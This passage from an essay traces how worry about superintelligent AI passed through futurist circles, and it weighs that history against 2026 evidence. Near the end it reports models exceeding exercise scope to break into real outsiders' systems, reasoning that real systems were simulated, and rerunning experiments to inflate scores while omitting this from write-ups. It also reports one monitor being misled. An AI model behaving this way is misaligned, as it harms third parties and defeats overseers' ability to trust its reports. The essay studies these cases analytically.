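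Russell was also using the networks' favorite text by then. On a slide for a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, *The Future of AI*, he quoted Good's line about the last invention that man need ever make. Like Clarke in *Playboy*, he left out the condition that the machine be docile. Around 2015 an academic editorial, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that philosophers of AI were paying more attention to risk and ethics, and mentioned recent efforts to set out a research agenda, including one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of Yudkowsky's organization.

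The networks may also have delayed academic interest by making the subject embarrassing. The astronomer Martin Rees took human extinction very seriously, and published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Yet Burden and colleagues report that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. He might have been more receptive if he had first heard the argument from a professor of control engineering.

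The stigma of associating with the Extropians can explain at most some of the delay. The group did not exist until 1988, and by then universities had ignored Good for twenty-three years. In those years a professor could have taken up the problem without being linked to the Extropians.

Universities would probably have taken up the question anyway once machine learning started to work, but perhaps ten years later than they did. Ten years is a rough guess based on the gap between the founding of the institutes at Oxford and Berkeley. It may well be too low, because by 2013 Russell had existing arguments to agree or disagree with, and a small number of people had spent years on the question. Without their work, a researcher alarmed by a new program would have had only Wiener's article, Good's paragraph and some novels to build on.

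### Three links, graded

People in these networks constantly met and read one another's work, so contact is usually easy to prove. It is harder to prove that they passed the worry about machines to one another. The table has separate grades for contact and for transmission of the worry.

| Link | Main evidence | Contact | Did the worry pass along it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good to the NASA report of 1982 | The report cites his 1965 paper | Shown | Likely |
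| L5 Society to Foresight Institute | The same people, and their testimony | Shown | Unproven |
| Extropians to Bostrom | Dated messages, and his own recollections | Shown | Likely |

The NASA team certainly knew of Good's paper, and their remark about the last machine we need ever build sounds like him, so the paper likely influenced them. But they had other sources on machines getting out of control, and could have written their pages on the off switch without it.

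The Foresight Institute's founders and first recruits came from the L5 Society, but the society's newsletter contained little about the danger of superintelligent machines. Drexler's concern about advanced machines seems to have grown out of his own work on assemblers. A letter or conference recording from the late 1970s could change this assessment.

Bostrom joined the Extropian list in 1995. He already knew of artificial intelligence as a field because his degree at Gothenburg had included it. In messages from 1998 and 1999 he argued with Yudkowsky about the danger, but these don't show where he first encountered it. The grade would rise to "shown" if he said that a particular exchange had alarmed him.

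### What critics make of the ancestry

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) use the same history to argue that the idea itself is flawed. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmism is close to Extropianism, rationalism is the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking, and longtermism holds that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

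Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century." They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for the harm their systems do.

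Some of the history is solid. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterward. There is also evidence from the Extropians' mailing list. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported on a message Bostrom sent to the list in the 1990s. Bostrom (2023) apologized for it and appended the result of an Oxford investigation, which concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Vice also noted that critics call eugenicist his concern about "dysgenic pressures", the fear that a population's abilities will decline because people considered less able have the most children.

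This is good evidence that eugenic ideas circulated among the Extropians, but much weaker evidence that the worry about machines depends on those ideas. Wiener's example of a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner doesn't rely on ranking people by intelligence. Weizenbaum is especially hard to fit into the theory of a single bundle, because he worried about computers and also compared Moravec's *Mind Children* to *Mein Kampf*. He made a charge rather like Gebru and Torres's from inside AI, more than thirty years before they did.

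Their thesis works better as an account of why people want to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's own research institute, DAIR, presents it that way and covers how AGI became a dominant goal of the field and why people are trying to build it. The Singularity Institute fits this account, since its founders first wanted to build a superintelligence.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their objection to a system whose applications are "undefined". An engineer can test a bridge or a medical program because he knows what it is for, but nobody can write a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to stick to defined tasks with safety protocols. Many people who disagree with them about the history could accept this without knowing anything about Huxley.

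In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, treats the fear of superintelligent AI and Silicon Valley's plans for settling other worlds and escaping death as parts of one faith, in which technology can solve every human problem. The membership of the L5 Society partly supports him, since Drexler, Moravec and Minsky were all concerned with both space settlement and superintelligent AI. But the fear does not depend on those plans. Wiener, Weizenbaum and Russell did not come to it through space colonies, and a badly designed machine would be just as dangerous to people who never left Earth.

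### Replies to the critics

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects the machines to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be to blame for the deaths of sick children. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI is among the most important technologies for the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections.

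Brennan objects to inferring a shared creed from shared assumptions. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. A theory that puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the same movement also can't explain why Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development and Andreessen wants to speed it up, which is the disagreement that matters to anyone deciding what to do about it.

In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told R. U. Sirius about encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and being very critical of it at first. Torres later became a longtermist, then rejected longtermism as harmful. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore support similar policies despite disagreeing about nearly everything else, which suggests that the case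 for a pause does not depend on the philosophy Torres rejects.

Brennan argues that the dispute is really about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years, whatever they think about future generations. This is nearly right, but views about future generations do matter when the risk is tiny. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act without counting anybody unborn. At one in a billion, the expected toll among the living is eight people, and only someone who also counts trillions of possible descendants would reorganize a budget around it. Brennan says that hardly anyone worried about AI thinks the odds are that low.

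Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true, but it can still be relevant. Anyone can check the reasoning about the bottle factory without knowing anything about Wiener. But most readers of a forecast that superhuman machines will arrive within thirty years have to rely on the forecaster's judgment, and they may reasonably want to know whether he also hoped the machines would save him from dying.

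## Which later assumptions and blind spots came from these channels?

Moravec, Good and Vinge all predicted when machines would match or surpass human intelligence, so anyone can check those dates. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later adopted some of these writers' assumptions and dropped others. Yudkowsky, for example, dropped the usual way of choosing a date.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Date given | Standing in December 2026 |
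|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Failed |
| Good, 1962: an intelligence explosion | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Failed |
| Good, 1970: the same machine | 1984 to 2004 | Failed |
| Most participants at a 1992 workshop: hardware equal to the brain | 2002 to 2032 | Met, on the usual estimates of the brain |
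| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | By 2023 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: the same event, not before 2005 or after 2030 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |

Good's forecast moved later over time. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion sixteen years away, in 1978, and in 1970 he put the ultraintelligent machine twenty-four years away, in 1994. In the reasoning Muehlhauser quotes for the 1962 guess, Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times the expense would then buy the intelligence of a human baby, and slightly more would buy that of "the baby Newton and better." Engineers would teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He put the cost at somewhere between $50 million and $5 billion. This argument doesn't explain why he chose 1978, but his idea that more money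 can make the same sort of machine much cleverer has aged well. Burden and colleagues report that researchers later found that language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, improve in a regular way as developers increase their size, training data and computing power.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that forecast failed in March 2023. GPT-4 could at that time complete tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes, with a success rate of about half, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. Vinge also gave a wider window, which has four years left.

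The 1992 estimate was the most accurate. Hardware had reached Moravec's original figure for the brain by 2004. Bostrom's highest figure from 1998 was 10,000 times larger, and the Frontier supercomputer passed it in 2022. If the minority at the workshop was right that single neurons do far more computing than that figure implies, it may be too early to judge the estimate.

Vinge thought the software would take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so self-aware machines would probably not appear until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

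Bostrom adopted Moravec's practice of using trends in computer hardware to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and he used Moravec's figure in 1998. Yudkowsky did not adopt the practice, and in his 2008 chapter for a book on global catastrophes he complained that futurists talk about hardware because it is easy to measure. By 2014 Bostrom was relying more on surveys of experts.

The old charts were also weak because they tracked the price of computing and not how much of it people would buy. Figures reproduced by Burden and colleagues show the computing power behind leading AI systems doubling about every two years until 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. Over five years, the old pace gives less than a sixfold increase and the fastest one gives almost 1,500-fold. Nobody could have predicted this from a chart of chip prices, because it depended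 on how much companies decided to spend.

Forecasters now extend a different curve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Import AI, this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026. The curve measures what the systems can do, so it avoids Moravec's biggest problem. But it depends on having suitable tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

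Agreement between forecasters was also weaker evidence than it looked, because forecasters who have all read Moravec do not provide independent estimates. Muehlhauser examined one collection of individual AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the first AI scientists, "a tight-knit group of futurists" from the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

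### Sudden self-improvement

The evidence of transmission is strongest for this assumption. Yudkowsky cited Good's 1965 paper for it in his 2008 chapter. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom repeated Good's idea that superintelligence could be the last invention humans need to make, and said that it might arrive suddenly.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile. If each splitting atom sets off, on average, slightly fewer than one more, the reaction dies out, and if it sets off slightly more than one, the reaction keeps growing. The comparison shows which number matters but not what it is for AI, and for years nobody had the data to estimate it.

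Critics argued from history. Burden and colleagues describe AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes before any new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies and concluded that they were rare. Their rarity lowers the odds of a sudden jump in AI but doesn't rule one out, because few earlier technologies could help design their own successors.

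By 2026 AI systems were helping with AI research, and researchers could test how much of it the systems could do alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their results with a human-developed technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for slower training, Sol's result achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did not fully match the technique either.

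Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call its recent progress exceptionally fast. Their test covered only one technique, and the standard was high because the comparison was with a human idea that had worked well enough to publish, while many human ideas fail. Still, Good's argument depends on a machine that can design its successor, and the systems tested could not reliably carry out one step of that work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, similarly concludes that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that much research is not like that.

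But a machine can speed up research without doing it alone. In the autumn of 2026 METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

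If the estimate is right, the researchers themselves must be working much faster than twice their old pace. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, derives this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
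2. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. If these matter equally and there is no extra computing power for experiments, doubling the output takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the necessary increase in labor keeps rising. Cotra puts it at roughly ten times by now.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a figure of about twelve times. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. Her third step is the objection Hanson raised in 1998 to argue against a runaway. She still finds, with that objection included, that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

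Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He estimates that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, one unit of progress at the loop's current strength would lead to between a tenth and a fifth of a unit more, which would lead to still less. The total would level off at 1.11 to 1.25 units, like a nuclear pile that never goes critical. Naam wrote this about six weeks before METR published its findings, and he said he might well be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

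METR's result supports Good on the direction of the effect, but it does not settle the disagreement, because a one-time jump and the start of a runaway can look the same after a year. A doubling of pace over a year, with people still doing part of the work, is much slower than the month or two, or day or two, that Vinge imagined. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, so another year of measurements should help distinguish a one-time jump from a runaway.

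### Inevitability through competition

The argument that rivalry makes the development of superhuman machines unstoppable appeared in the 1966 passage credited to Cade, in Drexler's book and in Vinge's paper. Yudkowsky repeated part of it in 2008, when he said that any plan requiring everyone on Earth to cooperate was unworkable. Bostrom argued in 2014 that people will eventually develop every important capability unless technological progress effectively stops. He wanted people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Drexler had proposed something very similar in 1986, and Bostrom had since hired him. The idea probably came partly from Drexler, though their working together does not prove it.

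Vinge expected people to carry on even in "deadly fear", and events inside the industry fit that argument well. Owen and Bye note that leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and that some of them also say self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a company could gain a decisive advantage by automating its research first, which is a reason to take people out of the process. Competition also limits what the public can learn. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

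There is some evidence against inevitability, though less than there is for it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown. A company that supports pacing while its own pace doubles has not shown that anyone can overcome the competition, but it is at least asking for the sort of agreement that Vinge thought useless.

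Vinge's claim was also about a world in which every government understood the threat. No such world has existed, so the claim is untested. Believing it still has consequences, because a developer who is certain that somebody else will build the machine anyway has little reason to hold back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shares Vinge's fear but not his conclusion. He expects a rapid runaway to go very badly, yet he writes, "We could stop the labs."

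### A single machine mind

Good wrote about "the first ultraintelligent machine", as if the second would hardly matter. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the first such machine to be very powerful because of "the maximum potential speed of self-improvement", as quoted by Burden and colleagues. If one machine can get far enough ahead within days, it has no rivals. Burden and colleagues call this picture a "brain in a box" and say it is what most people remember from Bostrom's 2014 book, although he also described many other scenarios there.

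The assumption of a single mind therefore came mostly from the belief in sudden self-improvement. It was never the only possibility these circles considered. Drexler proposed a market of many simple programs, Moravec expected competing companies, and Vinge included computer networks and enhanced people among his four routes to superintelligence. Later writers had these alternatives in the texts they were reading, but the argument was clearest with a single mind.

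In October 2026 no single machine was in the lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on an index that combines many tests, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. Four months is a short lead if research moves at its ordinary pace. But if research labor at the leading company were ten times as productive, those four months would be worth about forty months of work at the earlier rate, so the assumption that one machine would lead could still come true.

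People could also lose control to many machines. Burden and colleagues describe a scenario of Christiano's in which companies and governments give more and more work to systems with goals such as "reduce reported crimes", which are easier to measure than what people want. The systems get better at pursuing these goals every year, competition discourages anyone from withdrawing them, and human influence shrinks gradually, with no particular day on which the machines take over. This scenario doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and it is much closer to the 1966 passage about mechanical ministers than to Good's paper.

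"Single" has also become ambiguous, since one model can run in many copies. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, four runs of the same model attacked the same real company without coordinating.

### Stakes measured in the settlement of space

Moravec calculated in 1993 that the matter of the solar system could hold 10<sup>30</sup> cities of simulated people. Ten years later, in his paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom did a similar calculation for the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed 10<sup>13</sup> stars, enough computing power around each for 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for each mind. On these assumptions, every century of delay in settling those galaxies would lose 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives.

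Bostrom's calculation drew on the nanotechnology circle. He cited Drexler for the technology and Robert Bradbury, who had put Good's paper on the web, for the computing power of a star. No similar citation connects the calculation to O'Neill or the L5 Society, so that link is only a resemblance.

Bostrom and Moravec reached nearly opposite conclusions. Moravec wanted civilization to hurry so that it could outgrow its disasters. Bostrom reasoned that because the galaxies will last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who accepts his figures has a strong reason to go slowly with a dangerous machine.

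Nobody has settled space, so the figures are no easier to check in 2026 than in 2003. With such figures, a tiny change in the odds can also justify almost any expense, which is part of what Gebru, Torres and Becker dislike about these movements. Practical work on AI risk can do without these figures, and its findings matter even if people never leave Earth. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines whether the company's July models posed a catastrophic risk. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

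### What they left out

The clearest blind spot was systems trained on human writing. Good, Moravec and Drexler never described a machine that would learn most of what it knew by predicting an enormous quantity of human text. Good wanted teachers to bring the machine up like a child, Moravec wanted robots to learn from pain and pleasure signals, and Drexler wanted programs that did engineering without imitating people. Parts of the idea were available, though. Good expected a large neural network that could handle ordinary language, and Burden and colleagues note that Claude Shannon had described what was essentially a language model decades before anyone could build a good one.

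The omission affected how they pictured the danger. They often imagined a machine that fails because it does not understand what people mean. A model trained on human writing usually does understand, and the question is whether it acts on what it understands. Burden and colleagues report the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that this should be reassuring, since understanding an operator's intentions is part of being intelligent, and developers are therefore less likely to build a brilliant but obtuse machine. Bostrom had already given the necessary reply on the Extropians' list in 1998, when he distinguished understanding a morality from following it.

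Moravec expected people to buy general-purpose robots, and Drexler wanted the public to have limited assemblers. But writers in these circles gave little thought to what would happen if millions of people used a machine mind while its makers were still working out how it behaved.

In the fiction, governments usually built the superintelligent machines, as in *Colossus* and *True Names*. Moravec, the main exception, expected competition between companies to drive the process. Neither he nor the others foresaw a company that publicly warns about its product and invites inspectors in, but keeps the right to censor them. METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic, though it could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Drexler's 1986 proposal for a fact forum would have required more, since both sides were to argue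 over the facts in public.

**Law and public consent.** These writers did discuss law, but Drexler and Vinge both expected bans to fail, and the Extropians treated Bill Joy as an opponent for proposing limits. Their neglect of law was therefore partly deliberate, and it suited people who already distrusted governments. They gave less attention to measures between a worldwide ban and no rules at all, such as inspections, reporting duties and liability for damage. Lorica asks how a regulator would define AI-driven self-improvement. A law that depends on that definition could easily miss the arrangement METR found at Anthropic, where people and machines did the work together.

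Consent is a better example of a blind spot than law. Carol Stoker asked in Ohio whether anyone wanted the proposed future, but the other speakers treated her question as one about boredom. Drexler's fact forum would have given the public better information but no way to refuse.

**Harm well before superintelligence.** These channels had a mixed record on harm from less capable machines. Readers of *L5 News* worried about robots taking jobs, a contributor to *CoEvolution Quarterly* worried about surveillance from orbit, and NASA's 1982 report described even stupid self-copying machines as a possible threat. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that automation would replace "higher and higher level jobs" and that productive work would belong to an ever smaller elite. But he listed this as a "symptom" that the singularity was approaching. He was right that such harms might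 be warning signs, but they hurt people whether or not superintelligence follows, and he proposed nothing to help those who lost their jobs.

Carolyn Henson, Christine Peterson and Kathy Keeton were influential, but men heavily outnumbered women among the Extropians and made up most of L5's membership. Most of the discussion about what would happen to everyone else came from engineers, programmers and novelists. NASA's summer study was unusual in proposing to send a call for research to law and philosophy departments, but nobody funded the research.

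The effect of this absence is harder to show. A trade unionist might have asked Moravec why companies run by machines would go on paying the taxes that were supposed to support retired humanity, and a lawyer might have asked who would be liable for the Mailman. Neither question needed special expertise, and Krueger and Stoker show that one or two skeptics in the room could improve the discussion. But universities had many lawyers and economists who could have read Good in 1965, so people outside these networks also failed to ask.

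### What they saw early

The best early warning was that a machine may do what it was told in a way nobody wanted. Wiener published it in *Science* before the space and futurist circles repeated it through the NASA study's bulldozer driver, Minsky's afterword and Vinge's Mailman. Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates the same problem. The obvious correction is to order the machine to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. Burden and colleagues explain Bostrom's answer, which is that the machine can never be completely certain it has made a million, so it keeps counting and turns the planet into counting equipment.

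Later researchers also made the old worry about the off switch more exact. In work summarized by Burden and colleagues, Nate Soares and others considered a machine that assigns a value to having its shutdown button pressed. The machine resists shutdown if that value is too low, and behaves badly to get people to press the button if it is too high. If the machine is indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and cause a shutdown whenever the result would be less than excellent. This explains clearly why a machine would care about its off switch, which the NASA team had not managed to do.

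The incidents Anthropic described in September 2026 are a good real case to compare with these warnings. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured, and the models broke into outsiders' real systems. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide what had happened.

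This resembles the bulldozer driver in the crowded parking lot far more than a machine with plans for the world, although the driver was an idiot and these models were not. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence otherwise. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Making the evidence clearer during the task hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic called this biased reasoning. None of the writers from 1965 to 2000 described quite this failure, in which a machine can recognize the truth but reasons its way to a false conclusion so it can finish a job. People do this too, and the model may have picked it up from the human writing it was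 trained on.

The comparison has limits. Anthropic investigated its own models and had a reason to present the failures as narrow, though it also published the worst transcript and agreed to an outside investigation by METR. The September assessment did not cover a separate test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with internet access deliberately turned on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

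The other early prediction that held up concerned deception. The NASA team had argued in 1982 that machines could come to give false signals because such signals were advantageous, even if no one designed or intended them. Both models in Owen and Bye's test did something comparable. They reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would make a useless method look better, and their reasoning noted that this would inflate the scores. One described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with luckier results. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other model's write-up left them out.

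Training on rewards is a plausible cause, since it strengthens any behavior that scores well, whether or not the work is good. Anthropic says reducing such behavior gets harder as models advance. The cause of the biased reasoning is less clear. Anthropic found examples in its training records, but they did not become more common during training, so the NASA team's argument about selection does not obviously explain them.

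Machines now check other machines, as Drexler proposed, but the weakness in his proposal remains. Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on records of the incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning also led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.
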